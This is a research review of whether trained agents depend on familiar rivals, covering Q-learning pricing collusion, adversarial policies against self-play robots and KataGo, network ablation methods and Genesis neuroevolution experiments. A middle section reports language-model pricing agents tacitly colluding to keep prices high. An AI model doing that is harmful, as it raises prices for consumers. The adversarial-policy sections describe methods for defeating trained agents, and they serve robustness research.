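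The starting prices might explain some of the fall, because the researchers measured the original pairs after they had settled but started the strangers at random prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) provide evidence against this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs in the 15-price market, and 89 per cent of these returned to their usual prices from every one of the 225 possible starting points. They then paired strangers 2,000 times and averaged each pairing over all the starting points.

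| Swap experiment | Learning after the swap | Index | With the training rival | With a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | On | Profit | 0.85 | About 0.20 at first |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | Off | Profit | 0.70–0.87 | About 0 |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Off | Price | 0.67 | 0.13 |

The price index in the last row is based on prices instead of profits. If both sellers charge the same price, the demand formula implies that an index of 0.67 corresponds to a profit gain of about 0.86, and 0.13 to about 0.22, close to the figures in the first row. The conversion is rough for strangers because their prices often differ.

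Strangers did just as badly when they came from pairs that had settled on the same price, with an index of 0.138. If both sellers in each pair had charged one constant price, strangers that started at that price would have kept charging it, because each had learned to do so when its rival charged the same. They had trouble reaching that price from other starting prices.

Eschenbaum and colleagues found that programs with less information could avoid this problem. When each program received only its own last price, its profits with a stranger were almost identical to those with its training rival. At the higher cost levels, those profits were well above the competitive level. Such a program can't detect a rival's price cut, so it can't punish one. It also can't fit its prices to a particular rival's responses.

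### A rival that supplies the profit

A seller that charges a high price depends on its rival to do the same, because a cheaper rival would take more of its customers. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, a seller charging the monopoly price earns about 0.34 a period if its rival also charges that price, but only about 0.12 if the rival charges the competitive price.

The replacement test exposes this dependence, which a removal test would miss. With no rival in the market, a seller would earn at least 0.39 a period at any of the 15 prices, more than it could earn by sharing the monopoly profit. When it has a rival, it earns the extra profit from high prices only if the rival keeps its prices high too, and after training it could manage this only with a familiar rival.

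The loss was also usually limited, unlike Pink's collapse in Territory Paint Wars. Most of the mismatched sellers still earned roughly what they would have under ordinary competition. Prices fell below the competitive level in only 7.4 per cent of the pairings that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested.

### Whether the programs had learned to punish

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the response to a forced price cut but dispute that it was punishment. When they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. The return to high prices was not specific to price cuts either, since most pairs went back to the same prices whatever prices they started from.

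Another test paired the programs with a scripted seller that keeps its price high until someone undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. Starting from a high price, 77 per cent of the programs undercut this seller within four periods and never went back to cooperating. A program that had learned to expect punishment for undercutting any rival would probably have kept its price high.

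Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. After a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again, which they thought would be hard to explain if the pair were just drifting back to a resting point. This evidence isn't decisive, because prices set by two fixed tables can follow almost any path to their resting point, including one that falls first.

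Researchers also disagree about whether undercutting would be profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a single cut loses money in 92 per cent of pairs, but they calculated that the best long-run plan against a partner with a frozen strategy would raise profits by 17.5 per cent on average. In five pairs trained until they met the original stopping rule, the figure was 10.4 per cent. Calvano and colleagues had reported that their programs were missing out on only 0.2 per cent of profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the 0.2 per cent figure covers only single-step departures from a program's usual play, but the original paper describes a comparison with the best response. The two results have not been fully reconciled.

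The collapse after a swap doesn't depend on who is right about punishment, but it is less surprising if Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, because the programs then had no general rule to take with them. Some programs may well have one. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a Q-learning program that learned a simple rule that rewards mutual cooperation and responds to a price cut by charging the competitive price for one period. That rule gives any competitor who understands it a reason to keep prices high, so it should transfer better than a table of responses to one particular rival.

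### Rebuilding high prices after a swap

A firm could let its program keep learning after it met a new rival. Calvano and colleagues did this when they swapped the rivals of trained programs, though they turned off random exploration. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, which they took as confirmation that coordination was "almost completely pair-specific". The gain then recovered, and the programs settled in less than a tenth of the time their original training had taken. The final gain was somewhat lower than before the swap, but turning exploration back on restored the original level.

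Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that high profits returned when the programs kept learning, even if the new rival had a different cost. In those markets, each seller's average profit gain ended up between 0.65 and 0.88. The dependence is therefore reversible, at least for programs that can keep learning.

Recovery was fast only compared with the original training, which often took more than a million periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso put recovery at tens of thousands of periods. 30,000 periods would last about 15 weeks if sellers changed their prices every five minutes, or 82 years if they changed them once a day. Until they recovered, the sellers would earn less than they had with their old rivals.

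The faster recovery is also weak evidence that the programs kept something useful from their first partnership, because the original runs could not settle until random exploration had almost stopped, while the second round of learning had no exploration. A fairer comparison would pair untrained programs with exploration switched off from the start. Calvano and colleagues tried something similar in another experiment, setting every entry in the table to the same high value, and those programs learned to collude almost perfectly.

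These times apply only to Q-learning, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that this algorithm is especially widespread in real pricing. Q-learning is slow to learn because it corrects one table entry at a time. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied soft actor-critic programs, which can set any price instead of choosing from a fixed list. The successful runs again showed cooperation backed by punishment. Researchers would have to swap in a new rival to find out whether these programs recover any sooner with a stranger.

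### Language models as sellers

Pricing agents built on language models don't usually train together. They receive instructions and a record of recent prices, and can start charging high prices within a few hundred periods. The question for these agents is whether high prices depend on the type of rival rather than on a shared training history.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) paired agents based on open DeepSeek-R1 models in a similar market. They ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 periods.

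| Rival of a patient 32-billion-parameter agent | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| An identical agent | 22% |
| A smaller agent, with 14 billion parameters | 21% |
| An identical agent told to maximise immediate profit | 10% |
| A Q-learning program that was still learning | 8% |
| A frozen Q-learning program | 2% |

The Q-learning programs had trained with other Q-learning programs, so the language model was an unfamiliar rival. Neither version reached stable high prices with it in any run. Keppo and colleagues suggest that Q-learning programs can't interpret a language model's attempts to signal cooperation. But a frozen Q-learning program also fails with other Q-learning programs it hasn't met, so the result may be better evidence of its dependence on familiar rivals than of the language model's. The runs also lasted only 1,000 periods, and Q-learning programs needed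 tens of thousands to recover high prices with each other.

Changing the size of the model barely affected the price, although the mixed pair took an average of 458 periods to settle, compared with 195 for identical agents. Both models came from the same family, which may have helped them coordinate.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed models from different companies. Four sellers used the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, in 11 combinations with 20 runs of 200 periods each. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. GPT sellers gained nothing, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

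Taken together, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the uniform ones. Mixed markets that included Gemini had higher profit gains than uniform markets of the same models, while those that included Claude had lower ones. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market. Lee also cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in which pairs from different companies colluded about as much as pairs using the same model.

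High prices among language models thus depend on which models are in the market, but the competing sellers don't have to use the same model. These experiments compare markets that differ from the start, so they can't show whether an agent comes to rely on a particular rival during a run. Testing that would require replacing a seller after prices had settled. Lee's agents would suit such a test because they carry only a table of the last 20 periods and two short notes from one period to the next. An experimenter could replace the rival and either keep or erase that record, which would show whether experience with the old rival helps or hinders an agent facing a new one.

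## Simulated fighters that fall when the opponent does not fight

Simulated fighters suit a removal test better than pricing programs do, because an experimenter can leave the opponent's body in the arena and switch off its behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues ran this test in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) on robots trained by self-play. One robot had to run past a blocker to a finish line, and it nearly always got there when the blocker was limp. But the runner lost 86 per cent of the time to another blocker, which lay on the ground in contorted positions and never touched it.

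### Four games for simulated robots

The robots and their games came from Bansal and colleagues. Besides the Sumo contests described earlier, there were three games:

- In Run to Goal, two robots start face to face and race to goals on opposite sides of the arena.
- In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it.
- In Kick and Defend, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalie.

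Each robot had either a humanoid body with 17 powered joints or a four-legged body with eight. At each step, its network received the robot's joint angles, speeds and contact forces, along with the opponent's relative position and joint angles. The network then output commands for the robot's joints.

The rewards encouraged opponents to stay upright. A blocker that stopped the runner earned 1,000 points if it was still standing at the end and nothing if it had fallen. A goalie that kept the ball out earned an extra 500 for being on its feet. So runners and kickers trained mostly against opponents that stood up and moved purposefully, and their networks learned to respond to those opponents' joint positions. A network still produces commands when the opponent's joints are in other positions, but training has done little to make those commands sensible, and a few bad ones can cause a two-legged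 body to fall.

Training included some weak opponents, because the pool of past versions went back to humanoids that could barely stand. So the runner had probably met blockers that were lying down, but none that had learned to beat it from the ground.

### Limp, random and adversarial opponents

Gleave and colleagues froze the policies of the trained robots that Bansal's team had published. They then trained new adversarial opponents, each rewarded only for beating one frozen robot. These opponents needed less than 3 per cent of the original robots' training time.

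The comparison also included two untrained opponents. One moved its joints at random, and the other applied no force to them, so its body went limp. Run to Goal was left out because it closely resembles You Shall Not Pass. The table gives the opponent's win rate in the other three games, all with humanoid bodies. The first two columns come from slides by Gleave and colleagues that show one match-up per game, and the last column covers all the robots tested.

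| Game | Opponent from self-play | Adversarial opponent | Random or limp opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% | under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% | as much as 30–50% |
| Sumo | 71% | 63% | under 1% |

In the first two games, the adversarial opponent never stood up or touched the robot it was playing against. Gleave told the podcast AXRP (2020) that the goalie did not try to block the ball. It fell over and wriggled on the ground, and the kicker failed to kick.

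The runner easily passed the removal test, in which its opponent goes limp. It reached the line in about 53 per cent of runs against a trained blocker and in over 99 per cent against a limp one. Kickers also scored more often against a limp goalie. Useless goalies "won" 30 to 50 per cent of penalties, mostly because the kicker failed on its own. Neither robot needed an active opponent, and the runner did not fall merely because its opponent was lying on the ground.

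The random opponent tests whether unfamiliar movement is enough to defeat a robot. In You Shall Not Pass, random movement was as harmless as no movement. Gleave and colleagues concluded that most of the robots coped with ordinary unfamiliar behaviour, and that the adversarial opponents exploited a more specific weakness.

Sumo is harder to interpret because a limp humanoid falls over and loses the match. Its win rate of under 1 per cent is weak evidence of whether a trained wrestler can keep its balance when nobody pushes back. The adversarial wrestler couldn't win from the ground either, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three trained wrestlers fell over trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of matches. The adversarial wrestler won only 62 and 45 per cent of matches against the other two, less than ordinary trained opponents did. The first wrestler may have learned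 to lean on opponents that push back, which would make it dependent on being fought. A kneeling dummy that had not trained against that wrestler would test this better than either the limp opponent or the adversarial one.

The study has no robots that trained alone, so the four-cell figure can't be calculated. It could be misleading here anyway, because a runner trained on an empty course would probably do badly against any blocker, and that alone could make the figure large.

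### Hiding the opponent from the runner

An adversarial blocker could win by getting in the way or by affecting what the runner's network receives as input. To separate these, Gleave and colleagues masked the runner's view. They replaced the blocker's position in the runner's inputs with a fixed, typical starting position, while the real blocker went on behaving as before. These are the runner's win rates:

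| Runner | Against the ordinary blocker | Against the adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 52% | 14% |
| View masked | 22% | 99% |

Hiding the adversarial blocker from the runner helped the runner, which would not have happened if the blocker had been a physical obstacle. The runner therefore lost because of how it responded to seeing the blocker. Against the ordinary blocker, seeing the opponent raised the runner's win rate by 30 percentage points. More information never hurts an ideal reasoner, because it can ignore what doesn't help, but the runner had not learned when to ignore the blocker.

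The four results also form a cycle. The ordinary blocker beats the masked runner, which beats the adversarial blocker, which beats the runner that can see, which narrowly beats the ordinary blocker. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) suggests that this may be why self-play left the weakness in place, since self-play relies on the assumption that a policy which beats stronger opponents will also beat weaker ones. The original runner and blocker can't have been at a Nash equilibrium, because switching to the adversarial policy raised the blocker's win rate from 47 to 86 per cent. NashConv, the total the players could gain by switching policies, was therefore at least 0.39.

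An undated reimplementation, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found the same pattern in You Shall Not Pass. The runner won 30 per cent of its games against a new adversarial blocker and about 99 per cent against a limp one. When its view was masked, it won 99 per cent against the adversarial blocker and 25 per cent against the ordinary one. The page's text and tables give different figures in places, but both show these effects in the same direction.

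The reimplementation's results for Kick and Defend show that a mask can itself impair a player. Against a limp goalie, the three kickers scored in 41 to 61 per cent of penalties with their normal view, but in 1 per cent or less when masked. A limp goalie hardly stops anything, so the mask must have caused the drop. The kickers received the goalie's position relative to their own, and the reimplementation held that value fixed, so the goalie would have seemed to move with a kicker as it ran forward. According to the page, Gleave and colleagues had adjusted the masked position for the robot's own movement.

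Four-legged wrestlers were much less vulnerable. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because the opponent's joint positions make up 15 of a four-legged wrestler's inputs and 24 of a humanoid's, so an adversarial opponent has fewer numbers to influence. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

### How unusual the network's activity was

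Gleave and colleagues also looked inside the networks. Each unit in a network outputs a number, its activation, and the team recorded 128 activations per time step over 20,000 steps against each opponent. They fitted a density model to the activations recorded against one normal opponent, holding some back as a check. The model treats the data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters:

p(h) = Σₖ wₖ N(h; μₖ, Cₖ)

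Here h is the list of 128 activations, and N is a bell curve with centre μₖ and spread Cₖ. The weight wₖ is the share of the data in cluster k, out of 20 clusters. The average of ln p(h) over the steps recorded against another opponent measures how closely the network's activity resembled its activity in a normal game.

For example, suppose one unit's activations in normal games follow a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An activation of 0.5 has a log density of −1.04, and an activation of 4 has a log density of −8.92, so the second is about 2,600 times less likely under the model.

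Activations were least likely against adversarial opponents and only slightly more likely against random ones. In most games, activations against normal opponents from other training runs were almost as likely as those in the held-out data. This suggests that the adversarial opponents pushed the networks into states that were rare in normal play.

This evidence doesn't show that the unusual activations caused the defeats. Random opponents produced activations nearly as unusual, yet they hardly ever won in You Shall Not Pass or Sumo. In humanoid Sumo, even normal opponents from other runs produced activations as unusual as those produced by random ones. Falling may also cause some of the unusual activations, because the network receives the robot's own joint angles as well as the opponent's. A runner that is already falling will have unusual activations whatever started the fall. Comparing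 only the steps before the runner lost its balance would help separate cause from effect.

Masking gives stronger evidence about cause because the experimenter changes the input and measures the result. It shows that the view of the blocker mattered, but not which units made the agent fall in response. To find those units, an experimenter would have to change their activations directly, for example by disabling them.

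### Retraining the runner

After more training against only the adversarial blocker that had exposed its weakness, the runner lost to that blocker only about 10 per cent of the time, but forgot how to play against the ordinary one. Training against both blockers worked better. The adversarial blocker again won about 10 per cent of the time, though the ordinary blocker's win rate rose from 48 to 57 per cent.

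Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversarial blockers against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first had, with one winning 88 per cent of its games according to the slides, but they now won by lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave took this as a sign that the retrained runner was meaningfully more robust, since confusing it no longer worked. The runner does seem to have overcome that particular weakness, but it still lost most of its games to an opponent on the ground.

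The slides list one limitation of the study as testing only agents trained by self-play. Researchers can also find inputs that fool image classifiers, which train without opponents, so finding an input that makes an agent fail doesn't show that self-play caused the weakness. A control in which a runner trained against a blocker that never changed would help show whether it did.

### Superhuman Go programs

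The humanoid fighters were not very skilled, and better players might not have had the same weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by self-play and combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Adversarial opponents beat KataGo in over 97 per cent of games, even when it searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

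These opponents were poor Go players. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, records that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, beat the opponent that had beaten KataGo. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the same opponent won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero, another strong program. However, other programs shared KataGo's weakness, since human experts could use the opponent's strategy to beat several superhuman programs.

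The main weakness involved groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo misjudged whether such a group was in danger and let its opponent capture it. This weakness, exposed by replacement tests, is narrower than competitive overfitting usually is. KataGo plays extremely well against people, whose style differs from its own, but it had not learned to judge a kind of position that amateurs can learn to handle.

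Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was practice games that started from ring positions, which KataGo's developer had already added. For the second, they put KataGo through nine rounds of retraining, each against a newly trained adversarial opponent. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case KataGo's convolutional network was causing the weakness. A convolutional network builds up its evaluation from small patches of the board, which might explain trouble with large rings.

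The first two defences worked against the opponents they were designed for. The version that practised ring positions never lost to the original adversarial opponent, and the version from the ninth round lost only a few per cent of its games to earlier opponents. New opponents did much better against both defences. In the table, visits measure how much the defending program searches before each move.

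| Defence | Visits | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining, next opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of retraining, separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| The same separately trained opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

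The defences had some effect, since the separately trained opponent could hardly win once the defending program searched more, whereas the original opponent had beaten the undefended KataGo almost every time at 4,096 visits. But the separately trained opponent had used less than 5 per cent of the computing power used for the defending program. Most of the successful opponents still relied on rings, in variations that a person would find no harder to handle. One opponent found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

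Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation because the convolutional network has been ruled out as the sole cause, and a program that plays only its equal may never explore the positions that would correct its mistake. They reached this explanation by elimination, and every program in the comparison had trained by self-play. They propose training a Go program against a varied population of strategies, which would test this explanation directly.

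### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still treated this as an open problem in 2025. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites the defeat of KataGo and describes newer methods for finding weaknesses and training agents to avoid them. One, MADRID, looks for situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an opponent to produce them. Another, MAESTRO, varies the opponent and the environment together during training, so the agent learns to handle combinations of the two.

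*When Actions Disappear* (2026) found that self-play agents were also brittle when an adversary took away some of their actions. The experiments covered five learning algorithms and seven environments, including simplified forms of poker. Random removal served as a control, as random opponents had for the fighters. In one family of poker games, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with longer training. Because the adversary limits the agent's actions and leaves its opponent in place, these results are evidence of brittleness after self-play but not of dependence on an opponent.

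## What removing parts of an evolved network shows

Hiding the blocker's position from the humanoid runner removed one input to its network. Researchers can also remove parts inside a network, such as single units or connections, to see what they contribute. This is most worth doing when a network is far larger than its behaviour seems to require. Anushka Sharma, an undergraduate working alone, reports such a case in *467 nodes same behavior* (2026). In Genesis, her simulation of evolution, networks grew to 467 nodes when their environment evolved with them and to 52 when it stayed fixed, with no visible difference in behaviour.

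### A partner that is not a rival

In Genesis, the environment evolves alongside the agents through mutations to its terrain and physical structure. It isn't a competitor, because it gains nothing when an agent dies. Agents could still come to depend on a changing environment much as others depend on a rival, and the same tests can check for this.

Genesis has no fitness function, and agents survive if they stay within the physical limits of their world. Their networks start small and grow by NEAT, a method in which mutations add nodes and connections. Sharma ran both conditions for about 2,000 generations with the same starting agents, mutation settings and random seed. In both, the agents settled on a routine she summarises as "secrete, wait, move".

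Sharma also ran sham controls, in which the code for coevolution was active but the environment could not change. Their networks stayed near the smaller size of 52 nodes, though she doesn't give the exact count. The count matters because she has also described the 52-node networks as coming from Version 4 of Genesis and the 467-node networks as coming from Version 5. If the versions differ in anything besides the environment, it is fairer to compare the 467-node networks with the sham controls than with the 52-node networks.

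The evidence is thin. The size figures come from Sharma's forum posts, and nobody else appears to have repeated the experiment. She used a single random seed, and rerunning the program with it gave the same result. But the rerun used the same random numbers, so it couldn't show how much the result depended on chance. In the first post, she also calls the larger networks 38 times as complex, although 467 is only about nine times 52.

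LessWrong, the forum where that post appeared, automatically rejected it under a rule against text that a language model has written or edited. The rule does not concern the data. In another post about the project, *Does where you build from change what you can see*, Sharma discloses that she used a language model for editing and clarity.

Peer review doesn't settle the matter either. GECCO, a conference on evolutionary computation, accepted two short papers on Genesis for 2026. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, 2026) describes three experiments on whether evolution can keep producing novelty without a fitness function. The other, a late-breaking abstract that Sharma also lists as accepted, introduces the platform. Sharma has said that the two papers validate her pruning and her training under constraints, but her published summaries don't mention either method or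 give node counts. Her homepage lists the Version 5 findings under a separate abstract for a different conference. The code is public, so another researcher could run it with more seeds.

### What the sham control leaves open

Risto Miikkulainen, a co-creator of NEAT, saw an earlier version of the result and suggested that the cause was bloat, the build-up of useless structure that selection fails to remove. Sharma accepts that this is the most likely explanation, but asks why the sham controls would then have stayed small.

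The sham controls show only that the mechanics of coevolution don't produce large networks by themselves. Environmental change could still produce bloat, because each time the world changes, the few agents that happen to suit it may leave most of the descendants, spreading any useless nodes they carry. This would happen less often in a world that never changes.

A second possibility is that Version 5 may have kept a regulator from an earlier version of Genesis, which Sharma describes in *The fitness function is the bug*. In that earlier version, agents faced a metabolic penalty that rose with the length and complexity of their genomes. The regulator tightened the constraints when genomes became bloated and loosened them when the population was dying. If Version 5 kept it, a changing environment could kill more agents, which would loosen the constraints and reduce the penalty on large networks.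 A sham run would not trigger this. Sharma could check by recording how tight the constraints were in each condition.

NEAT divides its population into species to protect structural innovations, as *Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026) notes, so at least at first the division can preserve useless nodes. This counts against Sharma's further argument that NEAT should have removed such nodes because it uses species and new structure survives only if it helps. Later selection has to remove the useless nodes, and it may be too weak to do so in a system with no fitness score.

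The sham controls don't show that the environment has to respond to the agents, either. To test this, Sharma could record the sequence of environments from one run and replay it to a new population, as Zaman and colleagues did with parasites in Avida. If the new networks also grew large, a changing environment would be enough to produce large networks, even if it didn't respond to the agents.

Sharma had suggested something like this interpretation beforehand, which counts in its favour. In the earlier version, a measure of the agents' complexity levelled off between 140 and 155 in every successful run. One of her three explanations was that the constraints could change in strength but not in kind, and that complexity might keep growing if the constraints evolved too. The later result fits this idea, although it is based on a different measure.

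### Cutting connections and capping size

Sharma later revised her claim that behaviour had stayed the same. She now reports that behaviour changed some time after the networks grew, and that agents from the changing environment eventually did about four times as many different things as agents from the fixed one.

The delay may partly reflect how she measured behaviour. A measure coarse enough to classify every agent as "secrete, wait, move" would miss small changes and detect only the large ones that came later. The fourfold difference is also hard to interpret if each population was observed in its own world, because the same rules will produce more kinds of behaviour in a more varied world.

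Sharma then gradually removed connections from the large networks. Performance held until about 90 per cent were gone. She takes this as evidence that the networks had a working structure and were not bloated, but a bloated network could give the same result, since most of its connections would do nothing. If connections were spread evenly over the nodes, the remaining tenth would correspond to about 47 nodes, close to the size of the networks from the fixed environment.

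The order of the cuts would help to narrow this down. Suppose a network's behaviour depends on 20 connections and the rest are useless. Cutting the weakest connections first might spare all 20 until near the end, but cutting half at random would spare them all only about once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000001). So if Sharma cut at random, useless growth alone is a poor explanation. The network probably had many spare routes for the same signal, or her measure of performance may hardly have depended on the network. She doesn't say which order she used, or how the 52-node networks performed after the same kind of cuts.

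Sharma's other experiment is stronger evidence. When she capped networks at 52 nodes in advance, they stopped improving, which suggests that room to grow helped the agents evolve. The result doesn't show that a finished network uses its 467 nodes, because extra nodes can help evolution by giving mutation more material to work with, even if most of them never affect behaviour. Sharma also doesn't define "improving", which needs a definition in a system without a fitness score.

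Capping network size in the fixed environment would be a useful control. Networks there levelled off at about 52 nodes without a cap, so it should affect them little. Sharma could also let networks grow large, prune them to 52 nodes, and continue evolving them under the cap. If the pruned networks kept improving, the large size would have mattered only as an intermediate stage.

### Moving the large networks into a fixed environment

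Sharma's posts don't report moving the large networks into the fixed environment and the small ones into the changing environment, with mutation switched off. This would fill the four cells:

| Networks | Tested in a changing environment | Tested in a fixed environment |
|---|---|---|
| 467 nodes, from the changing environment | Familiar condition | Missing |
| 52 nodes, from the fixed environment | Missing | Familiar condition |

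If the large networks did better than the small ones only in the changing environment, their extra nodes would probably be helping them handle the changes. If they did better in both environments, the extra nodes would have a more general use. If large and small networks did equally well in both, that would suggest that the extra nodes were bloat. If the large networks did much worse in the fixed environment than in the changing one, that would suggest that they had come to depend on change.

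For the "fixed" environment, Sharma could use either the original one, whose terrain might be unfamiliar to the large networks, or a frozen version of the one they were already in. Freezing their environment would separate the effect of stopping its changes from the effect of unfamiliar terrain.

Sharma also suggests that nodes survive because the environment keeps shifting, so they are never useless for long enough to disappear. Letting evolution continue in the frozen environment would test this, since the networks should then shrink. They might shrink slowly, because selection removes useless nodes only if they reduce fitness, and in the Arizona desert the important effect of removal took years to appear.

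### Removing a part with and without the rival

Removing parts becomes more informative when an experimenter does it both with and without the competitor. Let R be the whole agent and R₋ᵢ the same agent without component i. The loss from removing the component is

Lᵢ(c) = J(R,c) − J(R₋ᵢ,c) with the competitor, and

Lᵢ(0) = J(R,0) − J(R₋ᵢ,0) without it.

The difference, Dᵢ = Lᵢ(c) − Lᵢ(0), shows whether the component matters more when the competitor is there. The invented robot that follows its rival scored 0.80 with the rival and 0.30 alone. Here are some made-up results from removing three of its components, with losses in brackets:

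| Component removed | Score with the rival | Score alone | Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.30 | – |
| Steering | 0.08 (0.72) | 0.03 (0.27) | 0.45 |
| Rival tracking | 0.30 (0.50) | 0.30 (0.00) | 0.50 |
| Ground search | 0.76 (0.04) | 0.06 (0.24) | −0.20 |

Rival tracking helps the robot interact with its rival, while ground search matters mainly when the robot is alone. Steering is a general skill, but its Dᵢ is almost as high as that of rival tracking because the intact robot scores higher with the rival present and so can lose more. Removing steering lowers the score by 90 per cent in both conditions, while removing rival tracking lowers it by 63 per cent with the rival and not at all without it. Experimenters should therefore report both absolute and percentage losses.

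An agent can have a component that serves its interaction with a rival without depending on that rival. For example, a robot might track its rival closely but search just as successfully without one.

Removing a component can also improve performance, just as masking the runner's view helped it against the adversarial blocker but hurt it against the ordinary one. Testing against only one blocker would have shown only one of these effects.

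### Two units that can replace each other

Removing components one at a time can miss important ones. Suppose that a network has two units, A and B, and either is enough to keep a robot on course. The table gives the loss from removing them, compared with two other arrangements:

| Removed | A and B interchangeable | A and B useless | A and B both necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
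| B only | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

Single removals give the same result for interchangeable units as for useless ones. Only the joint removal tells them apart. A simple measure of the difference is

Iₐᵦ = Lₐᵦ − Lₐ − Lᵦ,

where Lₐᵦ is the loss from removing both units. It is 0.60 for interchangeable units, 0 for useless ones and −0.60 when both are necessary. To divide the credit between A and B, one can average each unit's effect over both orders of removal. Removing an interchangeable unit first costs nothing and removing it second costs 0.60, so each gets 0.30. This average is known as the Shapley value.

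A rival's presence can make two components of a network interchangeable. Suppose a robot can find items either by following its rival or by searching the ground. When the rival is present, the robot does well after losing either ability, so an experimenter who removed one component at a time, and only during matches, could conclude that ground search is useless. Yet without ground search, the robot would fail when alone because it would have no rival to follow.

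The number of possible joint tests grows quickly with the size of the network and the number of nodes removed together. A 52-node network has 1,326 pairs of nodes, while a 467-node network has 108,811 pairs and nearly 17 million sets of three. Experimenters can avoid testing them all by removing whole groups, or by removing many random subsets and estimating which combinations explain the losses. Sharma's gradual pruning removes many connections together, but a single curve for the whole network doesn't show which connections can replace which.

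### Compensation and unnatural activations

A network may also adjust when it loses a component, even with its weights frozen. Suppose that unit A normally outputs 1, and unit B makes up any shortfall by outputting max(0, 1 − A). B outputs 0 as long as A works, so it would appear to do nothing in a recording of the network's activity. When an experimenter removes A, B outputs 1 and the behaviour continues as before. This differs from having interchangeable units, which may both be active all the time.

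When parts of a language model are disabled, other parts can take over their work. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, picks the right name to finish a sentence. They found that a few attention heads, which move information between words, copied the name to the output. When they disabled all of these heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5 per cent, because other heads copied it instead.

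Compensation doesn't seem to require special training. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, would encourage backups to develop. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated, even in language models trained without dropout. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found compensation in several families of models. It was usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes exceeded the original effect. A small drop in performance after a component is removed is therefore weak evidence that the component was unimportant. These studies tested language models, so they don't establish how often small evolved networks compensate.

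A large drop in performance after removing part of a network can also mislead, because removal may put the rest of the network into a state it has never been in. Suppose a unit outputs about 5 in every situation and the next unit subtracts 5 from what it receives. The first unit carries no information about the world, but setting its output to zero changes the next unit's result from about 0 to −5, which may ruin everything that follows. Setting the output to its average of 5 would change almost nothing.

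Replacing a unit's output with its average can introduce a value that the unit never produces in a real match. For example, a unit that outputs 0 when the rival is on the left and 1 when it is on the right may have an average of 0.5. Experimenters can instead copy in a value that the unit produced at another moment. They have to choose whether to take it from a match with the rival or from a run alone, since a value from a match may carry information about a rival that is no longer there. They could use the density analysis from Gleave and colleagues to check how unusual the resulting activity is.

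Damaging an equal number of components at random is another useful control. If random damage hurts a robot's performance as much as removing the part thought to track its rival, the loss is weak evidence that the part does track the rival. For Genesis, this would mean comparing the effect of removing the nodes that grew in the changing environment with the effect of removing random sets of the same size.

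### Removing parts of the process

The experiments so far remove parts from a finished network. Removing part of the process that produces the network tests something different, closer to the question about learning in the first section. In the earlier version of Genesis, Sharma used an archive that reintroduced old genotypes when diversity fell and cut back lineages that became too common. With this mechanism, 5 of 12 runs (42 per cent) failed, compared with more than 80 per cent without it.

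This suggests that the mechanism helped to keep evolution going, but doesn't show whether a finished agent needed it. The sample is also small, at 12 runs. Sharma gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 41 to 75 per cent for the success rate, but a standard calculation for 7 successes in 12 gives about 32 to 81 per cent. Her breakdown of the failures into 42.9, 28.6 and 28.6 per cent is possible with seven failures but not with the five in these runs.

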